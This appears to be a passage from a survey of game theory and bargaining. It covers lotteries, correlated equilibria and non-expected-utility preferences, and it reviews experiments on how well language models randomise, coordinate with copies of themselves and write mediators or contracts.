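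In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) argue that this type of deal is not clearly an improvement, even though everyone wants it. They compare two trades. In the first, Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice likes apples twice as much as bananas and Bob has the opposite taste, so they swap. In the second, Ann and Bill bet a dollar each on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann thinks the probability is ⅔ and Bill thinks it is ⅓. The equations for the two trades are the same, and each person expects to be a third better off. But unlike Alice and Bob's tastes, Ann and Bill's beliefs about the price of oil can't both be right.

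Gilboa and colleagues therefore add a condition to the usual test for an improvement. Everyone affected must prefer the new arrangement, and there must also be a single set of probabilities under which they would all prefer it. The oil bet fails this test because no shared probability could make both Ann and Bill expect to gain.

Parties can accept a deal that shares risk even if they disagree about its chance of success. In another of their examples, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose its $1 million investment if it fails. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own money. Barry, a risk-neutral investor, puts the chance at 30% and provides the money in return for half the profit. He expects to gain 0.3 × $5 million − 0.7 × $1 million = $0.8 million. Both would still want the deal if they agreed on either estimate.

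By this standard, the horse race improves on having no deal, since each player gets at least 2 whichever horse wins, but it does not improve on the fair coin. If the players agreed on each horse's chance of winning, any expected gain for one from switching to the race would be the other's loss. Each expects an extra 0.3 only because they disagree about those chances.

The shared probabilities don't have to lie between the parties' own estimates. Gilboa and colleagues reason that if any of the parties can be wrong, they can all be wrong. This makes the test lenient, but it also lets someone who knows the parties' utilities apply it without knowing their beliefs. The test is for judging deals from outside. It gives player 1, who is confident that Red will win, no reason to turn down the race.

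### Why people refused a better lottery

People may not agree to a draw even if they all know the odds and would benefit from it. Forges and Ray describe a Chicken experiment by Duffy and Feltovich in which people followed about 75% of recommendations when the device was a correlated equilibrium and 53% when it was not. With a coarse correlated equilibrium, people must decide whether to commit before they know what the device will recommend.

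*Nash vs. Coarse Correlation* (Georgalos, Ray and Sen Gupta, 2020) tested whether people would make that commitment. It used Moulin and Vial's three-by-three game with both 7s changed to 5s. The only Nash equilibrium, (Top, Left), pays each player £3. The device chose with equal probability between that outcome and two others, one paying £5 and £2 and the other £2 and £5. If both players committed, each would earn £3.33 on average.

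In each of 20 rounds, the players separately chose whether to let the computer play for them. If only one did, the computer played that person's part of the draw and the other could choose any action. Other groups played no game and chose between a certain £3 and a lottery with the same three prizes. In one version the lottery set only the chooser's payment, and in another it also set a partner's, as the device would have done.

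| Choice | Individuals who accepted | Pairs in which both accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery for oneself | 71% | – |
| Lottery for oneself and a partner | 66% | – |
| Device, new partner each round | 22% | 6.5% |
| Device, same partner throughout | 17% | 9.2% |
| Device, several sets of payoffs | 21% | 4.6% |

If people had been as willing to accept the device as they were to accept the lottery for themselves, both members would have committed in about half the pairs. Instead, in the main version of the game, both refused in 63.5% of pairs, and 78% of those pairs then played (Top, Left). People also became less willing to commit as the rounds went on.

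Risk aversion doesn't explain the gap, since most people accepted the same gamble when choosing alone. Even an agent with square-root utility would accept it, because it would value the three-prize gamble as much as a guaranteed £3.22. A dislike of unequal payments is also an unlikely explanation, because 66% accepted the two-person lottery, which produced the same inequality.

Georgalos and colleagues think the players were probably worried about what their partners would do. Someone who commits alone may have the computer play Middle or Bottom against a partner who has chosen the safe action. The average payoffs are:

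| | Partner commits | Partner refuses and plays the safe action |
|---|---|---|
| **Commit** | £3.33 | £1.67 |
| **Refuse and play the safe action** | £2.67 | £3.00 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to commit, and also for both to refuse. Committing is better only for a player who thinks there is at least a ⅔ chance that the partner will commit too. Only 22% of individual choices were to commit. At that rate, committing would have earned about £2.03 on average and refusing about £2.93, if those who refused always played safe. Game theorists call mutual refusal risk-dominant here, meaning that refusing is the better choice for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to commit or refuse.

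Players were about 16 percentage points more likely to commit if their previous opponent had done so, which fits this explanation. But hardly more pairs committed when players kept the same partner for all 20 rounds, even though this should have made it easier to build trust and given both players a chance at the £5 prize. Georgalos and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean uncertainty about the partner wasn't the problem.

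The players would not have faced this risk with the commitment devices of Kalai and colleagues, because those devices draw lots only if both players name the same lottery, and each player could have chosen the safe action as the fallback. Georgalos and colleagues did not test a commitment that took effect only if both players made it.

Refusing was also unusually attractive in this game, because it offered a certain and equal £3. Hervé Moulin suggested to Georgalos and colleagues a game with no such outcome. In its only Nash equilibrium, both players randomise evenly among three actions and average 1.67 each. A coarse correlated device would guarantee 3 to one player and 2 to the other, so the players would face a gamble only if someone refused it. If both refused, each would get less on average than the device guarantees.

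## Do agents that do not maximise expected utility accept lotteries?

The risk-averse agents that bargained over the painting and the vases still maximised expected utility, but many people don't choose this way. Agents that choose as these people do may still agree to a coin toss, but Nash's reasons for expecting agreement don't apply to them.

### The independence axiom

Expected utility depends on the independence axiom. *Learning in Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Preferences* (Phade and Anantharam, 2018) states it roughly as follows: if an agent prefers lottery L₁ to lottery L₂, then for any third lottery L and any probability α, it also prefers αL₁ + (1 − α)L to αL₂ + (1 − α)L. People in experiments systematically violate this axiom, even though L is the same on both sides and so seems irrelevant to the choice. The best-known example is a paradox Maurice Allais published in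 1953.

The table compares the agent whose utility is the square root of its money with another agent, the pessimist. The pessimist values each extra unit of money equally but squares probabilities. It values a lottery by starting from the worst possible prize and adding, for each step up to a better prize, the size of the step times the square of the probability of winning at least that prize. For each lottery, the table gives the certain sum that each agent considers equally good.

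| Lottery | Square-root agent | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| A: £25 for certain | £25 | £25 |
| B: 50% chance of £100 | £25 | £25 |
| Coin toss between A and £100 | £56.25 | £43.75 |
| Coin toss between B and £100 | £56.25 | £56.25 |
| Coin toss between A and B | £25 | £18.75 |

Both agents are indifferent between A and B. By the independence axiom, they should stay indifferent if a coin toss might replace either one with £100. Only the square-root agent does. With A, the pessimist is sure of £25 and has an even chance of another £75. It counts that chance as a quarter, so it values the gamble at £25 + ¼ × £75 = £43.75. With B, the chance of £100 is 75%, which the pessimist counts as 9/16, so it values the gamble at 9/16 × £100 = £56.25.

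Nash assumed that lotteries between two agreements produce values on the straight line between them, but this can fail when agents violate independence. Suppose the insist-or-yield game pays in pounds and both players are pessimists. A draw that gives player 1 the item with probability q is worth 2 + q² to player 1 and 2 + (1 − q)² to player 2. A fair coin is then worth £2.25 to each player instead of £2.50, and the lotteries between the two deals lie on a curve below the straight line. Nash's rule no longer selects the coin, because the product it maximises is about 5.06 for the coin and 6 for either deal.

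The two pessimists would still prefer the coin toss to the worse deal, because £2.25 is more than £2. This preference doesn't depend on squaring. Phade and Anantharam (2017), in *On the Geometry of Nash and Correlated Equilibria*, note that cumulative prospect theory, a leading alternative to expected utility, satisfies stochastic dominance. This means that moving probability from a worse outcome to a better one always improves a lottery. Any agent whose preferences satisfy stochastic dominance prefers a draw between £3 and £2 to a certain £2, and a higher chance of the painting to a lower one.

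More complicated agreements need different probabilities when the players are pessimists. In the renegotiation scheme of DiGiovanni and colleagues, tossing the fair coin 80% of the time gave each player the guaranteed 2. A pessimist values that arrangement at only £1.44. Pessimists would have to toss the coin about 94% of the time for the guarantee to be worth £2 to them.

### Liking and disliking mixtures

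The agents also differ in the last row of the table. The pessimist finds A and B equally good but likes a coin toss between them less than either. Dillenberger and Segal (2024), in *Allocation Mechanisms with Mixture-Averse Preferences*, call such preferences quasi-convex, the standard term. An agent with quasi-concave preferences instead likes a mixture of two equally good lotteries at least as much as either one. An agent that maximises expected utility is on the boundary between the two, since it is indifferent to mixing equally good lotteries.

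An optimist that takes the square root of each probability instead of squaring it has quasi-concave preferences. It values a 25% chance of £100 at £50, the same as £50 for certain. It values a coin toss between the two at about £57.

According to Dillenberger and Segal, risk aversion implies a dislike of mixing in several popular theories, including cumulative prospect theory. The experimental evidence is inconsistent. Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho, whom they cite, found that people disliked mixing when they stood to gain and liked it when they stood to lose.

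An agent that maximises expected utility can also behave as if it disliked mixing, a point that Dillenberger and Segal credit to the economist Mark Machina. This happens if it has to prepare before it knows the result. Suppose an agent will get one of two offices and must order furniture today. Either office is worth 10 with the right furniture and 6 with the wrong furniture. The agent values either office at 10 if it knows which one it will get, but a coin toss between them at only 8. The loss comes from ordering the furniture before the draw, so holding the draw first would remove it.

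### Sharing out goods by lot

A dislike of mixing changes which lotteries a group should use. Dillenberger and Segal consider ten thousand children and ten schools with a thousand places each. Giving every child the same chance of attending each school seems fair, and no other scheme is better for everyone if all the parents have the same preferences and maximise expected utility, but a better scheme always exists if the parents dislike mixing.

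To see why, suppose three pessimists are dividing a painting worth £100 to each of them and a print worth £25, so one of them must go without. If each has an equal chance of getting the painting, the print or nothing, each values this lottery at about £19.44. If instead one takes the print and the other two toss a coin for the painting, each has something they value at £25. Square-root agents would gain nothing from this change, because they already value the original lottery at £25.

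Dillenberger and Segal proved that this pattern is general. If everyone strictly dislikes mixing and the scheme is Pareto optimal before the draw, then for any three goods, at most one person can have a chance of all three. With ten schools, at most 120 of the ten thousand children could face a lottery over three or more schools. The rest would have a guaranteed place or a draw between two schools. The proof shows that any two people with chances of the same three goods can trade some of those chances so that both are better off. If they rank the goods alike, for example, one might take a larger chance of the middle good while the other takes larger chances of the best and the worst.

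The drawback of this improvement is that identical people get different lotteries, even if they find them equally attractive. Members who don't trust whoever hands out the lotteries may want to draw lots for them too. Whether this extra draw does harm depends on how they evaluate a lottery whose prizes are lotteries. If the three pessimists draw lots for who takes the print, an agent that multiplies the probabilities together finds that it again has a one-third chance of each outcome, which it values at £19.44. An agent that evaluates one stage at a time sees a draw among three positions worth £25 each, so it loses nothing.

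Two agents drawing lots between two deals face at most two outcomes, so the theorem is no reason for them to avoid the draw. The theorem matters more when a group has many different items to share out, such as places at different schools. If there are too few places and going without one is bad enough, the best scheme gives almost every child a draw between a place at one named school and no place at all, with lower odds for the better schools.

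### Valuing the draw itself

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond gave a reason to prefer a lottery to each of its possible results. Bradley and Stefánsson describe his example in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*. An impartial decision maker has one good to give to either Robbie or Bobbie, and doesn't mind which of them gets it. Many people would still say that tossing a coin is better than giving the good to one of them directly, because the coin gives both a chance.

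This preference conflicts with the assumption, which seems hard to dispute, that two options are equally good if they lead to equally good outcomes in every possible situation. Bobbie gets the good if the coin lands heads, and Robbie gets it if the coin lands tails. The decision maker is indifferent between those outcomes, so tossing the coin should be no better than giving the good to Robbie.

Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this compares only who ends up with the good and leaves out each person's chance of getting it. They suggest that chances have diminishing marginal value, so a half-chance of the good is worth more than half as much as the good. Suppose a chance p is worth √p. Giving the good to one person then has a total value of 1, while tossing a fair coin between two people has a total value of √½ + √½, or about 1.41. Preferring the coin toss is consistent, and Bradley and Stefánsson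 claim only that it is rationally permissible.

A decision maker with this preference also has a reason to avoid information. Once they know how the coin has landed, deciding that heads means Bobbie is just a way of choosing Bobbie, so they have to decide what each result means before looking.

### Why not toss again?

Critics argue that such preferences are self-defeating. Suppose the coin lands heads, so Bobbie should get the good. The decision maker now has the same options as before the toss, and still prefers a coin toss to giving the good to Bobbie. So the decision maker tosses again, and by the same reasoning never gives the good to anyone.

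Machina (1989) replied to this type of criticism in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991) explain his view in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*: preferences after the toss should take account of the risks already borne. Robbie lost, but he had a real chance of getting the good. A decision maker who remembers this wants to do after the toss what they planned before it.

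Machina also objected that the critics assume what they set out to prove. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes him as saying that the critics rely on consequentialism, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. That amounts to applying the independence axiom over time, but these agents reject the axiom.

Bradley and Stefánsson argue against tossing again because a second toss would destroy the equality that was the reason for the first. If the decision maker tosses again whenever Bobbie wins the first toss, Robbie's chance is ½ + ½ × ½ = 75% and Bobbie's is 25%. Alice could get the same advantage in a telephone coin toss by hanging up when she lost.

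They also consider a harder case. The decision maker can give the good to person R or toss a coin between persons B and G, in which case the winner gets slightly less out of it than R would. Before the toss, the coin may look better because it spreads the chances more widely. After the toss, it is tempting to ignore the result and give the good to R. A decision maker who expects to do that should skip the toss and give the good to R at once. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that B and G have already benefited from having a chance, and that abandoning the result would take that benefit away. This answer works only for someone who believes that a chance can benefit a person who had it and lost. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) also argues that bad results in a sequence of choices can't prove an agent irrational if it values its prospects in their own right.

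Dekel and colleagues show that, in games, Machina's solution conflicts with backward induction, the method of predicting play by starting from the last move. If an agent's choice depends on risks that have already passed, it can act differently in two identical situations, and an opponent has to know its history to predict what it will do. The solution also gives the loser of a bargaining lottery no particular reason to honour it, because the loser wants the prize, unlike Diamond's decision maker, who doesn't care who gets the good.

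### Nash's solution and a rational arbitrator

The bargainers in Nash's model maximise expected utility, but an arbitrator who does the same can't strictly prefer Nash's solution to every alternative when that solution is a lottery. In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2023) imagines an arbitrator who must award an indivisible item to one of two agents. Nash's solution requires a coin toss and rules out giving the item directly to either agent, so the arbitrator must strictly prefer the toss to both awards. But if u is the arbitrator's utility and a₁ and a₂ are the two awards, the toss is worth ½u(a₁) + ½u(a₂), which can't be more than both u(a₁) and u(a₂).

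Peitler turns this into an axiom called "no benefit of randomization". If a solution selects an agreement when lotteries are impossible, it must still select that agreement when they become possible. Nash's rule violates the axiom in the insist-or-yield game. The two deals tie, so the rule selects both when there is no coin, but it selects only the fair toss when there is one.

Peitler instead proposes rescaling each player's utility so that disagreement is worth 0 and that player's best result is worth 1, then maximising the sum. In the insist-or-yield game, each deal and every lottery between them scores 1 + ⅔, so the rule allows the fair coin but ranks it no higher than the deals or the other lotteries.

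Peitler argues that people like the coin for reasons that the theory leaves out. Losing a public coin toss may feel better than being passed over. A coin is also a natural way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from helping a friend. A rational arbitrator can accept all these reasons. To exclude them, Peitler suggests imagining that the arbitrator tosses the coin in secret and asks whether the toss still seems better than a direct award.

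This argument is more convincing for an arbitrator than for two agents bargaining on their own behalf. An arbitrator who is indifferent between two awards can choose either one, but when two bargainers each want a different deal, a rule that results in a tie doesn't resolve their disagreement.

### Bargaining without averages

Nash's formula multiplies two utilities, and those numbers have the meaning he gave them only under expected utility. Rubinstein, Thomson and Safra (1992), in *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, found a definition that uses only the bargainers' preferences. An agreement y is an ordinal Nash solution if the following holds for every other possible agreement x and every probability p:

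- If player 1 prefers getting x with probability p, and otherwise no deal, to getting y, then player 2 likes getting y with probability p, and otherwise no deal, at least as much as getting x.
- The same is true with the players' roles reversed.

In the definition, Player 1 objects to y by demanding x, and is willing to risk a breakdown in the talks to get it. Player 2 can resist if holding out for y at the same risk is at least as good for Player 2 as accepting x. Grant and Kajii, in *A cardinal characterization of the Rubinstein-Safra-Thomson axiomatic bargaining theory*, describe the solution as an outcome that is immune to such objections.

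If someone proposes an even split of the £100 between the risk-neutral agent and the square-root agent, the risk-neutral agent can demand £55 and accept an 8% risk of breakdown, because a 92% chance of £55 is worth £50.60 to it. The square-root agent must then either accept £45 or hold out for £50 at the same risk. It values a 92% chance of £50 at only £42.32, so it accepts £45, and the even split fails the test. The split that passes is Nash's solution, which gives the square-root agent £33.33. Rubinstein and colleagues showed that the two definitions always agree under expected utility.

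Outside expected utility, the conditions for an ordinal Nash solution are less simple. Hanany and Safra (2000), in *Existence and uniqueness of ordinal Nash outcomes*, worked out exactly when a solution exists and when it is unique. The effect of risk aversion is also harder to predict. Safra and Zilcha (1993), in *Bargaining Solutions without the Expected Utility Hypothesis*, studied a wide family of non-expected-utility preferences. According to Volij and Winter, they found no general rule and gave an example in which a bargainer loses, instead of gaining, when the opponent becomes more risk-averse.

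Volij and Winter got clearer results by using only the dual theory, which Menahem Yaari published in 1987. It reverses the roles of money and probability in expected utility. An agent values every extra pound equally but transforms probabilities, as the pessimist and the optimist do, so its attitude to risk is separate from how it values money. The pessimist is risk-averse because it squares probabilities, and the optimist is risk-loving because it takes their square roots.

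Dividing money fills the gaps between agreements for these agents, but lotteries don't. Volij and Winter combine two lotteries by averaging their payouts instead of their probabilities. They first rearrange the lotteries so that each agent's good results in one coincide with its good results in the other. Each agent then values the combined lottery at the average of its values for the two, so the feasible set is convex and Nash's formula applies. The method doesn't work for a painting, which the agents can't divide.

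If both bargainers are risk-averse, they divide £100 equally, however much either one dislikes risk, because a guaranteed split involves no risk. If both like risk, they draw lots for the whole sum, and the more risk-loving one gets worse odds. For example, if one treats its probability of winning as the square root of the true value and the other uses the fourth root, Nash's formula gives the first a two-thirds chance of winning. The second treats its one-third chance as if it were 76%, so it gives up little by accepting poor odds. Two risk-loving bargainers who maximised expected utility would use a fair coin.

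The ordinal solution can disagree with this result. When a lottery pays a single prize or nothing, the pessimist and the square-root agent make the same choices. The ordinal definition uses only lotteries of that type, so in a negotiation with a risk-neutral agent over how to split £100, the pessimist also gets £33.33, whereas Nash's formula applied to its dual-theory values would give it £50. Volij and Winter find a similar difference between two models in which the players take turns making offers. The results match Nash's formula when delay pushes the players to agree, but are very different when the pressure comes from the risk that talks will break down. A pessimist is therefore more vulnerable to an opponent who threatens to walk away than to one who stalls.

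### Following advice under prospect theory

Agents that transform probabilities may also respond differently to a mediator's private advice. In cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, a person judges outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and replaces probabilities with weights, which can differ between gains and losses. The pessimist is a special case of this theory. Kerim Keskin adapted correlated equilibrium to the theory in 2016. Players must still do best by following their private advice, but they compare their options using prospect theory.

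In the game of Chicken, the drivers' attitudes to risk change how often a mediator can get both to swerve. Suppose the payoffs are in pounds, the reference point is zero, and r is the probability that the other driver will swerve, given that this driver has heard "chicken". If the driver gives r a weight of w, obeying is worth 2 + 4w and daring is worth 7w, so the driver obeys as long as w is at most ⅔.

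| Drivers | Highest r at which they obey | Most often that both can swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimists (w = r²) | 82% | 69% |
| Risk-neutral (w = r) | 67% | 50% |
| Optimists (w = √r) | 44% | 29% |

Pessimists give more weight to the danger of a crash, so they are more willing to follow the device's instructions. Optimists would ignore even the device that chooses with equal probability among the three outcomes without a crash, one of which is both drivers swerving. An optimist told to swerve would value obeying at £4.83 and daring at £4.95.

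The other changes in Chicken are mild. Phade and Anantharam proved that in any game with two players and two actions each, if the reference points are fixed, every average of two correlated equilibria is still a correlated equilibrium. Each condition still only limits how likely the other player's two actions can be, as under expected utility.

In larger games this can fail. Phade and Anantharam give an example, adapted from one of Keskin's, in which player 1 chooses between a gamble and a safe action, and player 2 has four actions. Player 2's payoff doesn't depend on player 2's own action, so player 2 is willing to follow any advice. Player 1's payoffs are approximately:

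| | Player 2: I | Player 2: II | Player 2: III | Player 2: IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 gambles** | 4.60 | 3.30 | 0 | 1 |
| **Player 1 plays safe** | 1.99 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 1.99 |

Player 1 gives a 25% chance a weight of 0.308, a 50% chance 0.435 and a 75% chance 0.585. Two devices always recommend that player 1 gamble. The first recommends I or III to player 2 with equal probability, which makes the gamble worth 4.60 × 0.435 ≈ 2 to player 1. The second recommends II or IV with equal probability, which makes it worth 1 + 2.30 × 0.435 ≈ 2. Player 1 prefers either gamble to the safe 1.99, so both devices are correlated equilibria.

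Now suppose the mediator secretly tosses a coin to decide which device to use, and again tells player 1 nothing except to gamble. Player 2's four actions are then equally likely. Player 1 values the gamble at (1 × 0.585) + (2.30 × 0.435) + (1.30 × 0.308), or about 1.985, and plays safe instead, so the average of the two equilibria isn't an equilibrium.

The mediator can fix this by telling player 1 which device the coin selected. Player 1 then gambles in both cases, which produces the overall distribution that failed before. Under expected utility, the mediator never needs to give this extra information, because a player who would obey after hearing each detailed message would also obey after hearing only the recommended action. Phade and Anantharam show that this result, the revelation principle, fails under prospect theory. Mediators who can send richer messages can produce more outcomes,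 except in games with two players and two actions each, where recommending an action is still enough.

They also found that learning can lead players to outcomes that direct advice can't produce. Suppose player 2 cycles through I, II, III and IV. In odd rounds player 1 expects I or III with equal probability, and in even rounds II or IV. These forecasts are accurate on average, and player 1 gambles every time. In the long run, their play matches the same average of two equilibria that player 1 rejected when the mediator gave only direct advice. Players who respond to forecasts this accurate always end up in the set of correlated equilibria under expected utility, but under prospect theory they end up in the larger set that mediators can reach with richer messages.

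Finding a good device is harder too, because the incentive conditions are usually not linear in the probabilities. Phade and Anantharam found that, in a game with three actions per player, the acceptable devices can form separate groups. A mediator making small adjustments to a device couldn't move from one group to another without passing through devices that a player would disobey.

### Can such agents produce the draw themselves?

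Agents that dislike mixing have particular trouble with independent randomising. Dekel and colleagues explain that a player who strictly dislikes mixing would rather pick one action than randomise between several it finds equally good. Some games then have no Nash equilibrium. In the insist-or-yield game, two such players would lose the equilibrium in which they randomise separately but keep the two in which one insists and the other yields.

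Dekel and colleagues proved that an equilibrium always exists if each player imagines their own random choice happening first and judges each resulting lottery separately. If players instead imagine their opponent moving first, and still judge the game stage by stage, the usual proof that an equilibrium exists works only if they maximise expected utility.

Agents that dislike mixing can still use the sealed-envelope draw. If the other player picks a number at random, either number gives an even chance of winning. Choosing between them at random gives the same chance, so an agent that multiplies probabilities has no reason to object to doing so.

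## What do experiments with language models show?

The sealed-envelope draw is fair only if at least one player picks a number at random. In tests, language models randomise badly unless they can use a random number generator, even though they generate text by sampling from a probability distribution over possible next words.

### Choosing with given probabilities

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested three commercial models (Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash) and three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning). In one task, a model had to choose between two letters, such as J and F, picking one of them with a stated probability. Foster used nine probabilities from 1% to 99% and varied the letters and their order.

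When the models reasoned before answering, they almost always chose the likelier letter. Told to choose J with probability ⅔, they chose it nearly every time. Haiku and Gemini never chose the less likely letter. Luna chose it in 6 of 960 answers, when correct randomising would have produced about 166. Foster notes that Yang and Zhang reported the same pattern in 2025. Reasoning first can increase the error. Qwen3.8 missed the stated probabilities by an average of 9.1 percentage points when it answered immediately and 18.4 points when it reasoned first.

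At even odds, the models had no likelier letter to favor, and other habits influenced their choices. Luna chose the letter named in the instruction 84% of the time. Gemini chose it 35% of the time when it came first in the list and 67% when it came second, so its overall rate of 51% is close to even only because the two rates average out. In the envelope draw, an opponent who could predict a player's number 84% of the time would win 84% of the tosses.

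Foster also had the models make ten choices in a row while they could see their earlier ones. At even odds, five of the six then chose each letter about half the time, but by alternating, which made their next choice easy to guess. They switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive choices, compared with half for a fair coin. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas about 12 would be expected from a fair coin.

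A tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1 fixed most of this. The model set its own rule for using the number, for example choosing J if it was below ⅔. The table gives the average error over the nine probabilities, in percentage points. Even perfect randomising would show some error, because a limited number of draws rarely matches the odds exactly.

| Model | Without the tool | With the tool | Perfect randomising |
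|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

### Knowing when to randomise

In Foster's second task, nobody told the models what odds to use. They played a game in which one player, Row, wants to match and the other, Column, wants to mismatch. In one version the prizes, in dollars, were:

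| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | 80, 10 | 10, 20 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time and Column plays Left one time in eight. Each player's probabilities have to leave the other indifferent between its options, so Row's $80 prize changes how Column should play but not how Row should. If Row always plays Top to try for the $80, Column can play Right, and Row gets $10 instead of the $18.75 it could expect in equilibrium.

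All six models made this mistake when they reasoned without the tool. With prizes in these proportions, the models chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of their answers, and 96% of the people in an earlier experiment by Goeree and Holt chose it too. Many of the models had worked out the right odds first. Foster read 48 answers from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Haiku, and in every one the model calculated the equilibrium and then gave a reason for picking a single action. In one answer, Gemma 4 noted that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then wrote, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

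Access to the tool helped only the models that used it well. Haiku drew a number in nearly every decision and Luna in most, and Foster found no significant way for an opponent to profit from their habits. Gemma 4 drew a number in 98% of decisions when Row's two matching prizes were equal, but in only 7% when one was larger. An opponent that had studied Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Gemini or Nemotron could earn roughly 4% to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff, even though all four models had the tool. If many people delegate to the same model, an opponent may be able to use what it learns from one copy against the others.

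Foster suggests prescribing the odds and supplying the tool wherever the right odds are known. In 2025, Lingyu Yang studied a related arrangement in which the system provides the random choices. In an agreed lottery, the agreement already sets the odds, so the agents only have to carry out the draw.

### Coordinating with a copy

Two agents may not need a shared signal if each can predict what the other will do. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models in one-off games without communication. Each model played against a copy of itself and knew this. The researchers scored the total payoff from −1 for the worst possible outcome to 1 for the best. A score of 0 matched the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy.

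One of their examples has the same payoffs as the insist-or-yield game, with different labels. Each player chooses A or B, and they get nothing unless they match. Matching on A pays the first player 3 and the second 2, and matching on B pays the reverse. Two copies that both pick A do much better than the 1.2 each they would get by randomising independently. If the actions are called "insist" and "yield" instead, two copies that make the same choice get nothing.

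Sinishaw and colleagues found that thinking alike helped when players had to choose the same action and often hurt when they had to choose different ones. In games where the players had to differ, several of the eleven open-weight models scored below −0.5. Some models also did badly in games like the A-or-B example. One scored −0.88, as would happen if each copy kept choosing the option it preferred.

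The two commercial models did better. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best possible total in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four types, including those where the players had to differ, but 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three. The researchers left these two models out of their team games because of the cost. In team games with three actions, nearly all the open-weight models scored below the equilibrium score in most types of game.

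A high score doesn't mean the result was fair. A pair that always picks A gets the same total as a pair that tosses a coin between A and B, but always gives player 1 the larger share. The experiment had no version with a shared signal, so it can't show how much a signal would have improved the results. The models also didn't have to randomise, because they stated their odds and the researchers calculated the expected payoffs.

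### When the channel is corrupted

A shared signal is useful only if it reaches everyone unchanged. In the insist-or-yield game, if one player sees heads and the other sees tails, they both insist or both yield, and neither gets the item.

Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, tested groups of language models playing over a channel that altered their choices. In the main setting, five copies of a model took turns choosing "stag" or "hare", and each could see the earlier choices. Stag paid 4 if at least three players chose it and 0 otherwise, while hare always paid 2. The players' instructions were to help the group reach the best outcome. A program secretly reversed some players' choices, both in the public record and in the game itself, and made up a reason for each reversed choice.

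With one player's choices reversed, the group succeeded 97% of the time. With four players' choices reversed, it succeeded 12% of the time, but it would have succeeded 78% of the time if their original choices had counted. Most of the drop therefore came directly from the reversals. If all five players choose stag and the program reverses three of those choices, only two stags remain.

The next unaltered player was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag when the public record showed only stags than when it showed none. Liu and colleagues caution that this is only an association. Because the program changed the messages and the moves together, they couldn't measure the effect of false messages alone.

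### Writing mediators and contracts

If the loser of a lottery would rather fight than accept the result, the agents need a binding agreement, and they may have to write it themselves. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on writing such agreements in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In all four, everyone gains if everyone cooperates, but self-interested players end up defecting. As in Aumann's prisoner's dilemma, private advice alone can't prevent this.

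In one version, each model proposed a mediator, a public rule that plays for anyone who delegates to it. The models voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator. A good mediator for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. A player never does worse by delegating to this mediator than by playing alone.

In another version, the models proposed contracts that moved points between players according to their actions. In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If a contract makes a lone defector give the other player 2 points, cooperating is always the better choice.

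The researchers compared these arrangements with playing repeatedly and with letting players see each other's records. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

| Arrangement | Average over all pairings | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
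| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with their recent records | 0.32 | – |
| New partners, with their partners' records too | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any arrangement, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected nearly all the time. One well-designed proposal was often enough to get everyone to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma and a trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. Weaker models had more trouble using a good mediator, and GPT-4o and a small Qwen model often failed to delegate to the winning one. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one action was best and still randomised to "stay unpredictable".

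Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the results for particular pairings. They also did the random sampling themselves, because language models are known to be poor at it. The models did not need a lottery, because a single outcome, full cooperation, suited everyone. Choosing odds for an indivisible prize is harder, because every change in the odds helps one player and hurts the other. Contracts also require the players to have some way to pay each other, and a lottery is most useful when they don't.

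### Random draws in bargaining

Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, consider the earlier stage when people choose which agents will bargain for them. In an invented example, two owners need their agents to use the same message format but prefer different ones. As in the insist-or-yield game, a shared coin toss does better than independent randomising, giving each owner an expected payoff of 4 instead of about 0.92.

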